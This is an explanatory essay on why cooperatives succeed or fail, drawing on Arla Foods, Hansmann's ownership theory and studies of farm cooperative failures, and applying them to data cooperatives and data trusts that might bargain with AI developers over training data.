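# Why cooperatives succeed or fail, and what that means for collective data governance

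## What are cooperatives, data cooperatives and data trusts?

A cooperative is an enterprise owned and controlled by the people who use it, supply it or work in it, usually with one vote each. The world has three million cooperatives with a billion members, according to *Building a better world* (2025), a page by the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Most provide everyday goods and services such as milk, groceries, loans and housing.

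Over the past decade, lawyers, economists and computer scientists have proposed similar arrangements for data. In a data cooperative, members pool data, or rights over data, and decide together how others may use it. In a data trust, trustees hold those rights and must exercise them in the interest of the people concerned. Both ideas are now being applied to AI developers, the companies that train and sell general-purpose AI models. These companies train their models on text, images and recordings made by many millions of people, mostly without asking them. A single writer or patient has almost no bargaining power, but a large group might have some. Older cooperatives offer a long record of what happens when many small suppliers try to deal with a few large buyers.

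### A dairy cooperative at work

Arla Foods, a dairy group based in Denmark, belongs to about 11,000 farmers. It reported taking in 14.3 billion kilograms of milk in 2025 and making a net profit of €415 million on revenue of €15.1 billion. Under its *Articles of Association* (2023), any milk producer may apply to join, the board of directors decides on each application, and membership starts with the first delivery of approved milk.

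Arla's members must deliver all their cow milk to the cooperative, except what the household drinks, the animals eat or the farm sells directly to consumers. Danish members, however, may send up to 20 percent to other dairies. Swedish members may send up to half, because of commitments Arla made to Sweden's competition authority.

Each farmer who owns part of the dairy cooperative Arla has one vote, according to Arla Foods' *Arla Farmer-Owned Cooperative*. Voting through local districts and regions, the farmers choose 175 representatives, who sit with 12 elected by employees. The merger with the German dairy group DMK adds another 25 farmers, according to DMK Group's *Democracy*. The representatives set the guidelines for the milk price, elect most of the board and decide how to use the year's surplus. But Arla divides the seats among geographical areas according to each area's share of the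 equity, so a farmer's vote carries more weight in areas with more equity per member.

A cooperative returns its surplus to members in proportion to how much each bought or sold through it. The US Department of Agriculture calls this a patronage refund and says cooperatives calculate it once a year, after deducting all expenses from income. Members usually leave part of the refund in the business as capital.

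Arla Foods' Board of Representatives voted 180 to 0 to pay out 2.2 eurocents per kilogram of milk for 2025 (*Board of Representatives approves highest-ever supplementary payment of EUR 296 million*, 2026). Arla kept a further 0.87 cents per kilogram. A hypothetical farm that delivered a million kilograms and held an average amount of capital would receive about €22,000 on top of the ordinary milk price. Arla would retain €8,700, with €3,100 in an account in the farmer's name and €5,600 in a common fund. An investor-owned dairy would instead divide its profit by shares held, regardless of how much milk the shareholders produced.

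A farmer who wants to leave gives at least 12 months' notice and takes the balance of their individual account, but has no claim on the common fund. Anyone who leaves in breach of the rules pays a penalty and may also owe compensation.

These rules follow a general pattern. The International Cooperative Alliance's *Cooperative identity, values & principles* includes voluntary and open membership, equal votes for members of primary cooperatives, little or no return on the capital members must contribute to join, and surplus shared according to members' use of the cooperative. USDA's *Members Make Co-ops Work* (1993) gives a shorter test: users own the business, control it democratically and benefit "in proportion to use".

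Cooperatives differ in who their users are. *Types of Cooperatives*, from the Nebraska cooperative development centre NCDC, distinguishes producer cooperatives, owned by farmers and other producers, from consumer cooperatives, owned by their customers, and worker cooperatives, owned by their staff. Arla is a producer cooperative, as is CROPP, which sells its members' organic milk and eggs under the Organic Valley brand (University of Wisconsin Center for Cooperatives, *Cooperatives in Wisconsin*). Landmark Services, also in Wisconsin, sells fuel, fertiliser and feed to its farmer members, so they are its customers too.

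The distinction also applies to AI, because people supply an AI developer with writing, use its products, and in some cases do paid work for it. A group that organises people as suppliers may want higher data prices, which the same people would end up paying as customers.

### Four ways to pool data

*Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) defines a data cooperative as a member-owned organisation in which people voluntarily pool their data, control its use together and share the benefits. Members keep the rights over their own data. The cooperative looks after the pool but does not own it in the usual sense, since ownership normally means being able to exclude others. The paper also limits the term to organisations that follow the cooperative principles, which is stricter than common usage. *Data cooperative*, a glossary entry by Fink (2024), uses the term for an intermediary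 that collects members' data and trades it for their benefit, with a board that owes the members care and loyalty.

Fink describes a technical arrangement that helps members keep control of their data. An outside company sends its query or algorithm to the cooperative, which runs it and returns only the answer. Members can withdraw permission at any time because the data never leaves the cooperative. This suits a medical study but fits AI training less well, because the developer wants to keep a model that has already learned from the data.

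A data trust relies on the trustees' legal duty to protect its members' interests, where a cooperative relies on voting. A trust is an old arrangement in English law in which one person holds rights and must use them for another's benefit, and a court can intervene if that person does not. In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), the law professor Sylvie Delacroix and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence proposed using trusts for personal data. Under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people already have the right to see what an organisation holds about them, to move it elsewhere and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. Few people use these rights, and one person's request changes little, so people would pool their rights in a trust and independent trustees would exercise them for everyone. Someone joining a social media site would name her trust instead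 of clicking through the site's terms, and the site would handle her data on terms that the trustees had negotiated.

The trustees would owe the beneficiaries undivided loyalty, a fiduciary duty stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. They could charge for their work but could not profit from the trust, and in a dispute they would have to prove that they had acted for the beneficiaries. The American law professor Jack Balkin proposes instead giving online companies themselves limited fiduciary duties to their users. Delacroix and Lawrence object that a company cannot be wholly loyal to users while it also owes its shareholders the most profitable use of those users' data. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. Their objection is hard to answer for any company that depends on users' data for its income.

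They also responded to a legal report for the Open Data Institute, a body that promotes data sharing, which had concluded that data is not property and so cannot form the basis of a trust. They argued that trustees hold rights rather than things. For example, a solicitor who keeps clients' money at the bank has only a claim against the bank, but the clients are still protected.

The most distinctive part of the proposal is its call for many trusts. One might open its members' records to medical research, while another might insist on payment or share as little as possible. People would choose among them and switch when their views changed. For this to work, new trusts must be easy to found, data must be secure, and people must be able to move and erase their data in practice. When Delacroix and Lawrence wrote, the EU's GDPR allowed people to have a non-profit body complain on their behalf,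 but its wording did not extend this to exercising their rights of access, portability and erasure, so they called for legislation.

Delacroix and Lawrence were less certain about how people should join and leave a trust. People who already worry about their data would join first, which could leave out the most vulnerable. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore considered placing everyone who made no choice in a publicly funded default trust, as some countries do with pensions, but warned that such paternalism needs easy opt-outs and regular review. Leaving is difficult because a smart device may record a whole household, and it is unclear which part of the record a departing member can take. Delacroix and Lawrence also expect a trust's influence over companies to grow with its membership, so giving people many trusts to choose from could weaken each one.

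*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes the opposite design, a single public trust for training data. Its trustees would collect material from the web and from users, control developers' access to it, and verify developers' claims that they use only the trust's data. The trustees would act for the public as a whole, so nobody would join or leave.

Mendonça and colleagues use "data union" to mean a group that negotiates with outside companies over pay, privacy or other terms for its members' data. A data cooperative focuses instead on running a shared pool of data. Collecting societies, which are much older, license the copyrighted works of many authors or musicians together and share out the fees, so a radio station doesn't have to find every songwriter.

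| | Who decides | Who owes a duty to whom | Who receives the gains | How one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy cooperative (Arla) | Elected farmer representatives and the board they choose | Board to the cooperative; members must deliver their milk | Members, by business done | 12 months' notice; takes the individual account only |
| Data cooperative | Members, usually one vote each, often through a board | Board and managers to members | Members, in money or services, or a cause they support | Withdraws permission for future use |
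| Data trust | Trustees, within the trust's terms | Trustees to beneficiaries, with undivided loyalty | Whoever the terms name; trustees may take a fee | Moves the rights to another trust |
| Data union | Negotiators with a mandate from members | Depends on the legal form | Members, through better terms | Ends the mandate |
| Collecting society | Members and board, under its statutes | Society to the rights holders it represents | Rights holders, after costs, usually by use of their works | Withdraws the rights, usually after notice |

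Real organisations do not fit these categories so neatly. Delacroix and Lawrence allow for a trust whose terms require the trustees to consult the members continually. This would in effect be a cooperative, with a stricter duty on the people in charge. ODI's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* notes that people use the same term for different arrangements and different terms for the same one, so an organisation's rules on voting, duty and exit are a better guide to what it is than its label.

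### What AI developers train on, and who can refuse

The bargaining power of any of these bodies depends on what its members can withhold. Ordinary people have the most control over their future conversations with AI models, while a profession has the most control over expert work its members have not yet done. Neither has much control over what is already public.

Most of the text used in a language model's initial training comes from the public web. People can stop publishing or delete their pages, and website owners can require a login or ask automated collectors to stay away. None of these steps removes copies that developers already have. People who post on a company's platform usually depend on that company to block collectors.

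Licensed archives are collections, such as newspaper back issues, photo libraries or scientific journals, that a developer pays to use. The rights holder, often a publisher, can refuse to license them. The journalist or scientist who wrote the material has a say only if she kept her rights or her contract gives her one.

Developers also pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and others to write model answers, set problems or draw up marking schemes. This material does not exist until someone agrees to make it, so members of a profession can gain bargaining power by refusing. But a developer who needs, say, fifty radiologists can hire any fifty who are qualified, so refusing works only if most qualified radiologists join in, including those in other countries.

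Users' conversations with a model show what people ask for and where the answers fail. Users can keep their conversations out of training by not using the product or, if the developer allows it, by opting out. Businesses can prohibit training on their conversations by contract. One person's refusal makes no difference to the developer, but refusal by a million people might.

The last kind is human judgement of model answers. People see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those marks, then adjusts the first model until its answers score well with the second. Paid raters can refuse the work and users can ignore the rating buttons, but the developer can often find other raters or have an AI model do some of the judging.

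### How data differs from milk

Data is non-rival, meaning that many people can use it at once without using it up, whereas a litre of milk that goes to Arla cannot also go to another dairy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, adds that cleaning, documenting and hosting a dataset still take labour and machines that somebody has to provide. A data cooperative can therefore have high costs even though each further copy of its data is nearly free.

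Because data is non-rival, a cooperative can sell the same data repeatedly, but it can also lose buyers when members share their data elsewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cooperative of translators licenses 100,000 corrected translations to one developer for €200,000. It can then license the same set to a second developer. But if half the members also post their translations on an open website, the cooperative still has all its data but may well have lost its buyers, at least for that half. A dairy farmer who sells outside a cooperative deprives it only of that farmer's milk, whereas a single copy of a member's data can supply every developer in the world, and the cooperative cannot take it back.

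The other difference is that data about one person reveals things about others. The clearest example is genetic data. Delacroix and Lawrence point out that a genome also carries information about relatives, so one person's decision to share it can expose a sibling's true parentage, and police have traced suspects through relatives who uploaded their DNA to a family-history site. The same is true of everyday data. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) reports that Divya Siddarth, then a political economist at Microsoft, argued that an email belongs as much to its recipients as to its sender, and a photograph to everyone tagged in it. She concludes that rights over such data, and the bodies that manage them, should be collective.

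A developer can use some people's records to draw inferences about others who never shared theirs. Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients give a developer their records, and its model learns that a certain pattern of sleep and shopping tends to precede an illness. The developer can now apply that finding to the other 800, who agreed to nothing. Their refusal protects them less than they would expect. The developer also loses less when they refuse, which lowers the price any holdout can ask.

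Pooling therefore only partly answers Siddarth's point. If members of a cooperative vote to sell their data, their relatives and the people they correspond with bear some of the consequences but have no vote. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest, as an idea to explore, a family trust in which a person entrusts genetic data for the benefit of children or other relatives. The trustees would then owe their duty to people who contributed no data. This is easier to picture for a family than for everyone who resembles the members statistically.

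A data cooperative or trust that wants to deal with AI developers has to pass three tests: bargaining, participation and representation. The bargaining test is whether its members control something that a developer needs and cannot get more cheaply elsewhere. The participation test is whether enough people join, contribute, vote and stay when people who do none of this also benefit. The representation test is whether the people in charge know what the members want and act on it, including when the members disagree. A body that spoke for many people might also ask to help write the documents developers publish on how their AI models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. But a mandate to negotiate the price of data does not obviously include that, and the models' behaviour affects a great many people who would never be members.

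## When does it make sense for the people a business deals with to own it?

Investors own most large firms, but dairy farmers own Arla, and in many communities in the American West customers own the company that distributes their electricity. In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, the law professor Henry Hansmann (2006) explains why different groups own firms in different industries. His theory also bears on whether people who contribute data should own the body that licenses it, leave that body to trustees, or deal with an ordinary company.

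Hansmann uses "patron" for anyone who deals with a firm as a supplier, customer, worker or lender. A firm's owners are the people who have both the right to control it and the right to keep its net earnings. The right to elect a board is enough to count as control. The two rights usually go together because people who control a firm without receiving its earnings have little reason to run it well. The owners are nearly always one class of patrons, though in theory someone who isn't a patron could hold both rights. Even an investor-owned company is a kind of cooperative, whose members supply capital and receive votes and profits in proportion to the amount they supply.

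Any choice of owner brings two sorts of cost. Patrons who do not own the firm lose something by dealing with it at arm's length (the costs of contracting), while the owners have to watch managers, bear risk and decide together (the costs of ownership). Hansmann argues that the efficient owner is the group j for which this total is smallest:

Oⱼ + Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ

Here Oⱼ is what it costs group j to own the firm, and Cᵢⱼ is what group i loses in its dealings with the firm when j is the owner. The sum runs over every group of patrons because a change of owner affects all of them. For example, a firm that belongs to its customers has less reason to overcharge them, but its lenders may trust it less. So if the patrons who suffer most in the market would be very bad at owning the firm, the total may be lower if another group owned it.

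### What patrons lose when others own the firm

The simplest cost of contracting is market power. Crop buyers in the United States grew large because handling grain or fruit is cheaper in bulk, and each bought from many small farmers. Farmers responded by forming marketing cooperatives, which handle a large share of the country's basic crops, from corn and wheat to oranges and nuts. Brokers collectively owned stock exchanges while each exchange had little competition, but many exchanges moved to investor ownership once new technology let traders go elsewhere.

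A patron can also start with many choices and lose them by investing in the relationship, a problem economists call lock-in. Bank of America created the Visa card and licensed other banks to issue it. Those banks worried that Bank of America could exploit them once they had committed, and their resistance held back the card's growth. Bank of America eventually sold Visa to the hundreds of banks that then issued it.

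Unequal information causes losses even where there are many sellers. In the early twentieth century, farmers could not judge what was in a bag of fertiliser or hybrid seed, and investor-owned producers took advantage, so farmers set up supply cooperatives to make and sell these products themselves. Investor-owned firms regained the market only once farmers could check quality, which federal disclosure rules helped make possible.

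Long contracts create risks that customer ownership can reduce. Under a whole-life insurance policy, a customer pays premiums for decades in return for a fixed sum at death. Inflation, economic growth and death rates determine whether the policy favors the customer or the insurer, and nobody in the early nineteenth century could forecast them. When policyholders own the insurer, what they lose as customers comes back to them as owners. Customers also had reason to fear that an investor-owned insurer would gamble with their premiums and go bankrupt. In the United States, only policyholder-owned firms managed to sell whole-life policies until states began to regulate insurers' reserves in the middle of that century.

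Hansmann uses the same fear to explain why investors own many other firms. A company that borrowed all its capital on long terms could take wild risks with it or pay it out to the owners. Regulators can check an insurer's reserves, which are mostly financial investments, but they cannot easily judge whether a manufacturer's projects are too risky. Making the suppliers of capital the owners removes the temptation to exploit them.

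In a review of Hansmann's earlier book, *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), Eric Orts highlights Hansmann's recognition that market dealing can be adversarial and unpleasant, and that many people would prefer a more trusting relationship. Some contributors might therefore want a data cooperative even if it earned them nothing.

### What ownership costs the owners

Owners bear the firm's risks. Shareholders can reduce their risk by spreading their savings over many companies, but a supplier who has put everything into one cooperative cannot. Hansmann doubts that this matters much, because families own most of the farms that grow America's grain, even though they bear heavy risks from volatile prices and often depend on one crop.

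The second cost is watching managers, which some patrons do better than others. Farmers know their cooperative's business and notice quickly when it performs badly. But Hansmann does not think this ability has much effect on who owns a firm either. Employees should be good at watching their bosses, yet scattered shareholders, who are poor at it, own many of the largest firms. The boards of most American mutual life insurers have in effect chosen their own successors, because policyholders were too dispersed to control them. He concludes that keeping vulnerable patrons from having to deal with a firm owned by somebody else is much more important than giving them close control.

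He gives the most weight to the difficulty of deciding together. Owners have to inform themselves, argue and build coalitions, and a majority vote can still produce a bad decision when their interests differ. Firms give up other benefits to avoid these problems. Agricultural marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although handling several would spread their risks, because members who grow the same crop want much the same from the cooperative. Leading American law firms used to divide their profits among partners strictly by age, apparently to avoid quarrels about who deserved more, even though this removed any financial incentive to work harder.

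As further evidence, Hansmann notes that shop owners collectively own the franchise company in many hardware and grocery chains, but rarely in fast food. A fast-food chain has to punish outlets that let standards slip, if necessary by expelling them, and co-owners who expect equal treatment find that hard to do to one another. A data cooperative would face a similar difficulty if it had to expel members who sold the same data elsewhere.

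### Firms with no owners

Sometimes patrons are very vulnerable to exploitation by a business but too scattered to govern it. Hansmann's example is a donor to a charity such as Oxfam, who pays for food to reach famine victims in a distant country and can't check how much her gift delivered. Donors would not use an investor-owned relief company, because it could keep the money. It would also be impractical for them to own the charity themselves, because most have only a brief connection with it.

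The solution is a nonprofit, which Hansmann calls a firm without owners. Its managers control it but may not distribute its earnings or assets to themselves, so they gain less by cheating the people who rely on them. Weak financial incentives might also make them lazy, but Hansmann expects pride, professionalism and attachment to the organisation's aims to keep them working. A data trust has a similar structure, since its trustees cannot profit from it either.

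This explanation, known as contract failure, is the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist, according to *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a law review article that revisits it. It applies less clearly to a data trust than the Oxfam example suggests. In a reply to a critic of his original article, Hansmann stressed that contract failure is much weaker among nonprofits that sell services than among those that rely on donations, and a trust funded by licence fees would be closer to the first kind. But its contributors resemble donors in that they hand something over and cannot see what happens to it.

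*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms, and argues that comparing how much each kind of manager personally gains from cheating is the wrong way to judge this. If the paper is right, a ban on distributing profits will not protect contributors unless someone also enforces the trustees' duty of loyalty.

### Who should own the body that licenses the data?

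When an intermediary gathers data from many people and licenses it to AI developers, the question is who should own the intermediary, not who should own the developers. Similarly, Arla's farmers own the dairy but not the supermarkets that sell its butter.

Data contributors face all four of the risks Hansmann describes. They may find only a few intermediaries willing to deal with them. Someone who has built up years of records with one intermediary may be unable to move them elsewhere. Contributors cannot see which models were trained on their data, and nobody can predict what a developer will want to do with it in ten years.

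*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) analyses this last difficulty as a problem of incomplete contracts. No contract can list every future use of the data, so someone must have the right to decide on unforeseen uses. If the firm holding the data decides, it may exploit those uses at the contributors' expense. If each individual decides, people tire of consent requests and may refuse by default. A regulated intermediary with fiduciary duties avoids both problems, but it may serve its own interests, come under the influence of an interested party or grow too dominant.

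The following figures are invented. They show annual costs, in thousands of euros, for the same intermediary under different owners.

| Who owns the intermediary | Contributors' contracting costs | Cost of ownership or of overseeing managers | Cost of outside capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Contributors from the general public | 0 | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Nobody (nonprofit or trust) | 20 | 15 | 20 | 55 |
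| Contributors from one profession | 0 | 15 | 20 | 35 |

When investors own the intermediary, governance costs little because they all want a return on their money, but contributors lose 50 through low prices and uses they would have refused. Ownership by contributors from the general public removes that loss. However, informing themselves, arguing and living with compromises cost them 45, and lenders charge an extra 20 because they have no control over the firm. The trust still costs contributors 20, since trustees can be careless or mistaken about what people want, and it also has to pay for outside capital. But it avoids most of the cost of collective decisions and has the lowest total cost of the three.

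If the contributors all belong to one profession and want similar things, their cost of ownership falls from 45 to 15. The cooperative's total cost is then 35, compared with 55 for the trust. With the other figures unchanged, a cooperative costs less than the trust whenever its cost of ownership is below 35.

So the theory predicts trusts for the scattered public and cooperatives for groups whose members have similar stakes. People with the same job title may not have similar stakes. Freelance translators who sell each text have an interest in the price of translations used for training, whereas salaried translators may care more about whether the resulting model replaces them. A cooperative of freelancers alone might be cheaper to run than one for the whole profession, but it would control less of the supply.

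The trust's advantage over investor ownership in the example is small and easy to lose. If disloyal or careless trustees raised contributors' losses from 20 to 26, the trust would cost 61, more than the investor-owned firm. The trust would also lose its advantage if, roughly as happened with fertiliser, disclosure rules cut contributors' losses under investor ownership, say from 50 to 40, for a total of 50.

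Nonprofit savings banks went through a similar change. According to Hansmann, they arose in the early nineteenth century because depositors could not trust investor-owned banks to keep their money safe for years. Regulation and deposit insurance later removed that reason for them. Garrido-Merchán reports that Hardjono and Pentland (2019) modelled their data cooperative on the credit union, a closely related institution owned by its members. Good data regulation could likewise weaken the economic case for data cooperatives and trusts, even though campaigners often want both the regulation and the organisations.

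A trust and a large cooperative are also less distinct in practice than in the table. If the members of a public data cooperative stopped voting, they would save most of the 45 that governing costs them, but they would have to rely on the managers' good faith. Their costs would then be close to the trust's. Hansmann makes the same observation about mutual insurers, which are formally cooperatives but have mostly operated as nonprofits. By his reasoning, a cooperative with passive members may still protect them, because no outside owner profits at their expense.

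Hansmann's sum includes only costs to the firm's patrons, which is a serious omission for data. In the hospital example, most of the patients affected had no dealings with the developer. In *The foundations of the "public organisation"*, Sacchetti and Borzaga (2020) extend his model to costs that fall on outsiders, and suggest that where these are high, a firm may need to give several groups of patrons a share in its governance. Hansmann's evidence suggests this would be difficult. Two or three owners with different interests often reach agreement, but firms with many owners almost always limit ownership to one class of patrons. A trust may work better because, like the family trust that Delacroix and Lawrence suggest, it can serve outsiders without giving each of them a vote.

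### Are the forms that survive the efficient ones?

Hansmann inferred these costs from which forms of ownership are common, rather than measuring them directly, and he acknowledges that little rigorous evidence exists on how they trade off. The inference works only if ownership can pass easily from one group to another and if law, tax and regulation do not strongly favour a particular form. He thinks both conditions hold reasonably well in the United States and roughly in most other developed economies.

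Hansmann's own examples show how much law can affect who owns a business. Restrictions on who could own American medical practices kept doctors in partnerships, and many practices changed form after federal legislation overrode those restrictions in 1973. MasterCard, which its member banks had owned from the start, converted to investor ownership in 2006 under the threat of antitrust action. Consumer cooperatives in Sweden grew large partly because the country long had no antitrust law to restrain other sellers. Orts reports that Hansmann's book treats investor ownership as dependent on law, technology and culture, so Hansmann would probably accept much of this criticism.

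He also warns that the survival of nonprofits proves little about their efficiency. The managers of a nonprofit gain nothing personally by selling it to a more efficient firm and may lose their jobs. A nonprofit can also carry on indefinitely without earning a return on its capital, which no investor would allow. Nonprofit savings banks, for example, kept a large presence long after deposit insurance had made them unnecessary. The prediction in favour of trusts for data therefore has weaker historical support than the one in favour of cooperatives among people with similar stakes.

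In *Governing the Firm* (2003), the economist Gregory Dow asked why workers so rarely control the firms they work for. Worker-controlled firms cluster in professional services, crafts, construction and low-skill services such as refuse collection and taxis, and they are uncommon in large-scale industry that needs a lot of capital. Dow attributes this pattern mainly to the difficulty of starting such firms, rather than to workers managing them badly. Hansmann's formula leaves out this difficulty because it compares the costs of firms that are already running.

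Trouble getting credit is a large part of what holds back worker-run firms. New ones rely almost entirely on their members' savings and retained profits. Most workers have little wealth and cannot pledge their future labour as security for a loan. Dow (2025), in *The labor-managed firm, Herbert Gintis, and me*, adds that lenders have reason to fear that the members of a worker-run firm with a large debt could run down the machinery, pay themselves more and then default. The owners of an investor-run firm can cheat its workers too, but the workers notice when wages stop and can leave at once.

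Hidden information also discourages worker ownership. A founder with a good idea cannot easily prove that it is good, so workers will not pay much to become members, and she earns more by starting a conventional company. Employees considering a buyout cannot rely on what the owners tell them about the firm's prospects. They could investigate for themselves, but those who did would spend their own time and money on work that benefited the whole workforce.

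Dow's evidence fits this explanation. In a study of Uruguayan firms in 112 sectors between 1997 and 2009, worker-run firms were 29 percent less likely than conventional ones to close in a given period, and most of this advantage was in services. French data show that worker-run firms in most industries produced more with their own methods than they would have with conventional firms' methods. In 90 British manufacturing industries in the early 1980s, heavy capital needs and risk discouraged new worker-run firms more than new conventional ones.

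Survival figures could make worker-run firms look more durable than they are if people start them only where conditions suit them. A later French study allowed for this by comparing worker-run and conventional firms whose businesses and founders were similar at the start, and found that they survived about equally well. This result is weaker than the Uruguayan one, but it still contradicts the view that worker-run firms are rare because they fail more often.

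Dow's book covers control by workers or investors, but not firms run by consumers or suppliers of raw materials. Paid raters and other experts who write training material are close to his workers, while people whose posts and records end up in a dataset are more like suppliers. His argument therefore applies to data cooperatives partly by analogy, and some of it may apply less strongly. A data cooperative needs no factory, so it may need less capital. But its main asset, the data, is poor collateral for a loan because it still belongs to the members under the definition Mendonça and colleagues use.

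The problem of who pays to start a cooperative fully applies here. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the profession in the table has 5,000 members. A cooperative would save €25,000 a year compared with investor ownership, or €5 per member. If founding it cost €100,000 in legal work, software and recruitment, the savings would cover that in four years. But no individual member would spend €100,000, or even give up a few weekends, to save €5 a year. An investor who founded a data company, however, could expect to keep most of its profits.

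The small number of data cooperatives is therefore poor evidence that they are inefficient, though it does not show that they would do well either. Dow supports subsidies for gradual employee buyouts, but he thinks federations of worker-run firms offer the best hope of getting new ones started. A professional association or trade union could play a similar role for data cooperatives, since it already has staff and some money and can spread the founding cost across its members.

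## Why do cooperatives fail, convert or last?

Many of the problems that established cooperatives face come from what their members own. A shareholder in a listed company can sell her shares at any time, at a price that reflects what investors expect the company to earn. A member of a traditional farm cooperative usually cannot sell his stake, gets back only the sum on the books when he leaves, and benefits only while he trades with the cooperative. Michael Cook, an agricultural economist at the University of Missouri, calls such arrangements vaguely defined property rights. Cook and Iliopoulos (1999), in *Beginning to Inform the Theory of the Cooperative Firm*, trace five problems to them: free riding, horizon, portfolio, control and influence.

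### Five problems with what members own

Both outsiders and members can free ride on a cooperative. A grower who refuses to join a bargaining association may still receive the price it negotiated. New members may also benefit from investments that earlier members paid for, as Iliopoulos explains in *Long-term Financing in European Agribusiness Co-operatives* (2002). Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 farmers each put €10,000 into a cheese plant that earns them an extra €100,000 a year, or €1,000 each. The cooperative then admits 25 more farmers, with farms of the same size, without asking them to invest. If the plant is already full, each farmer's gain falls to €800. Farmers who expect this will invest less at the start.

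The horizon problem arises because a member's benefits stop when he stops trading with the cooperative. Suppose a dairy cooperative proposes an advertising campaign that costs each member €1,000 and should raise each member's income by €200 a year for ten years. A farmer ten years from retirement gets back €2,000. A farmer three years from retirement gets back €600, less than he paid, so he has reason to vote against the campaign and ask for bigger payouts now. Iliopoulos expects the conflict to be sharpest over advertising and research, which leave little that a cooperative can sell. But Olesen (2005), in *The Horizon Problem Reconsidered*, argues that a cooperative can fully repay members who leave, and that it will invest too much if the majority then sets the exit payment in its own favour.

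The portfolio problem is that members can't easily spread their investment risk, a difficulty Hansmann counts among the costs of ownership. A wheat farmer with savings in the cooperative's flour mill can't move them elsewhere and still deliver wheat to the mill, so she may press the board to choose safe projects even when riskier ones would earn more.

Members find it harder to control managers because a cooperative has no share price to fall when its managers do badly. If the manager of a grain cooperative buys a loss-making feed mill, members may keep getting the usual price for their grain and learn about the losses only from the annual accounts.

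The influence problem arises when members lobby managers over where to build the next plant, who should bear the overheads and whether a load of fruit deserves the top grade. Some cooperatives pay an outside company to do the grading because growers put so much pressure on the managers. Iliopoulos and Hendrikse (2008), in *Influence Costs in Agribusiness Cooperatives*, found in a set of case studies that the costs of lobbying were higher where members wanted different things, were older on average or sold several products, and lower where managers were well paid, professional and powerful. However, a manager strong enough to ignore lobbying is also harder for the members to control.

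Iliopoulos tested whether clearer rights help, using accounts and questionnaires from 127 American farm cooperatives that together made more than 75 percent of the sector's sales in 1996. Members had stronger incentives to invest where the rules defined their rights well, such as through closed membership, binding delivery contracts and tradable shares. The result is suggestive, but investment per member is bound to look higher in cooperatives with closed membership, because they generally make farmers buy shares before they can deliver anything.

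In *Rethinking incentive problems in cooperative organizations*, Borgen (2003) makes the more basic objection that the whole list of five problems assumes members think like investors. A farmer who wants a reliable buyer for his milk may not care that he cannot sell his stake at a profit. Borgen is probably right about many members of many cooperatives. These problems matter most when a cooperative needs a lot of money from its members, or when members start to think of their stake as savings.

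### How a cooperative can make itself look unnecessary

Cook also describes a life cycle, which *Cooperative Longevity* (2018) summarises in five phases. Farmers have an economic reason to act together. They design the organisation. As it grows, its members' interests drift apart. Its leaders recognise the trouble and look for the cause. Finally, they choose whether to carry on as before, reinvent the cooperative's purpose or rules, spin off a new organisation, or leave cooperative ownership. Cook thinks carrying on as before usually leads to the last of these. Small adjustments, which he calls tinkering, can keep a cooperative in the growth phase for a long time, and one that reinvents itself can start the cycle again.

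Boland and McKee (2009), in *The Restructuring of Dakota Growers Pasta Company*, point out that Cook had no data for his theory when he proposed it in 1995. The later version draws on interviews, workshops and focus groups with more than 5,000 cooperative leaders. It is therefore a careful summary of what experienced people have seen, but it shouldn't be used to predict when a particular cooperative will break up.

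Members often begin to question a cooperative because it has succeeded. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the only mill in a district pays €200 a tonne for wheat. Farmers set up a cooperative that pays €230, and the mill has to match it. A farmer now gets €230 from either buyer, but the cooperative holds back €5 a tonne as capital and expects him to attend meetings, so each farmer does better by selling to the mill. If they all do that, the cooperative closes and the mill can go back to €200.

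Something like this happened in the United States in the 1980s. In 1982 cooperatives handled 30 percent of what American farmers sold and 28 percent of what they bought for production. A farm depression began the next year, and by the time it eased four years later both shares had dropped to 25 percent. Farmers complained of "cooperative baggage", meaning slow decisions, too much politics and capital returned too late. Cook and Iliopoulos report that scholars considered this reaction rational. Competition from cooperatives had already changed how rival firms behaved, so prices now differed little between the two, and members noticed the drawbacks of membership.

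But the same complaint can be justified. If new buyers have arrived for other reasons, the private mill will keep paying €230 after the cooperative has gone, and the farmers lose nothing by letting it close. Members usually have to judge which situation they are in before they can see what happens to prices.

### Thirteen cooperatives in trouble

A run of bankruptcies and conversions among large North American farm cooperatives began in 2000. *Cooperative Conversions, Failures and Restructurings* (Fulton and Hueth, 2009) collects thirteen case studies to investigate the causes. Four of the cooperatives failed, which here means bankruptcy, closure or a start-up that never got going. Five converted to investor ownership, and four restructured, for example through alliances or new ways of raising capital. Because the editors chose cooperatives that were in trouble or changing, the cases can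 show how cooperatives fail, convert or restructure, but not how often they do.

Many of the cooperatives had trouble raising capital. Four of them, Tri Valley Growers, the Rice Growers Association, the poultry cooperative Lilydale and the Saskatchewan Wheat Pool, were also poorly managed and performed badly. Their managers had responded to tight markets with bold new ventures, mostly in processing and marketing, and borrowed because members could not supply enough capital. Most of these four also had boards that failed to keep a check on managers. At least three of the thirteen cooperatives had problems with fraud or misreported accounts.

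Two of the failed cooperatives had a counterpart in the same industry that survived. Farmers' Rice Cooperative outlived the Rice Growers Association, and Pacific Coast Producers outlived Tri Valley Growers. Both survivors concentrated on serving their members, and the surviving rice cooperative limited itself to bulk handling and processing. Because the survivors had the same form of ownership as the failures and faced the same markets, Fulton and Hueth suggest that poor management may explain such failures better than any flaw in the cooperative model. There are only two pairs, but they are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the book.

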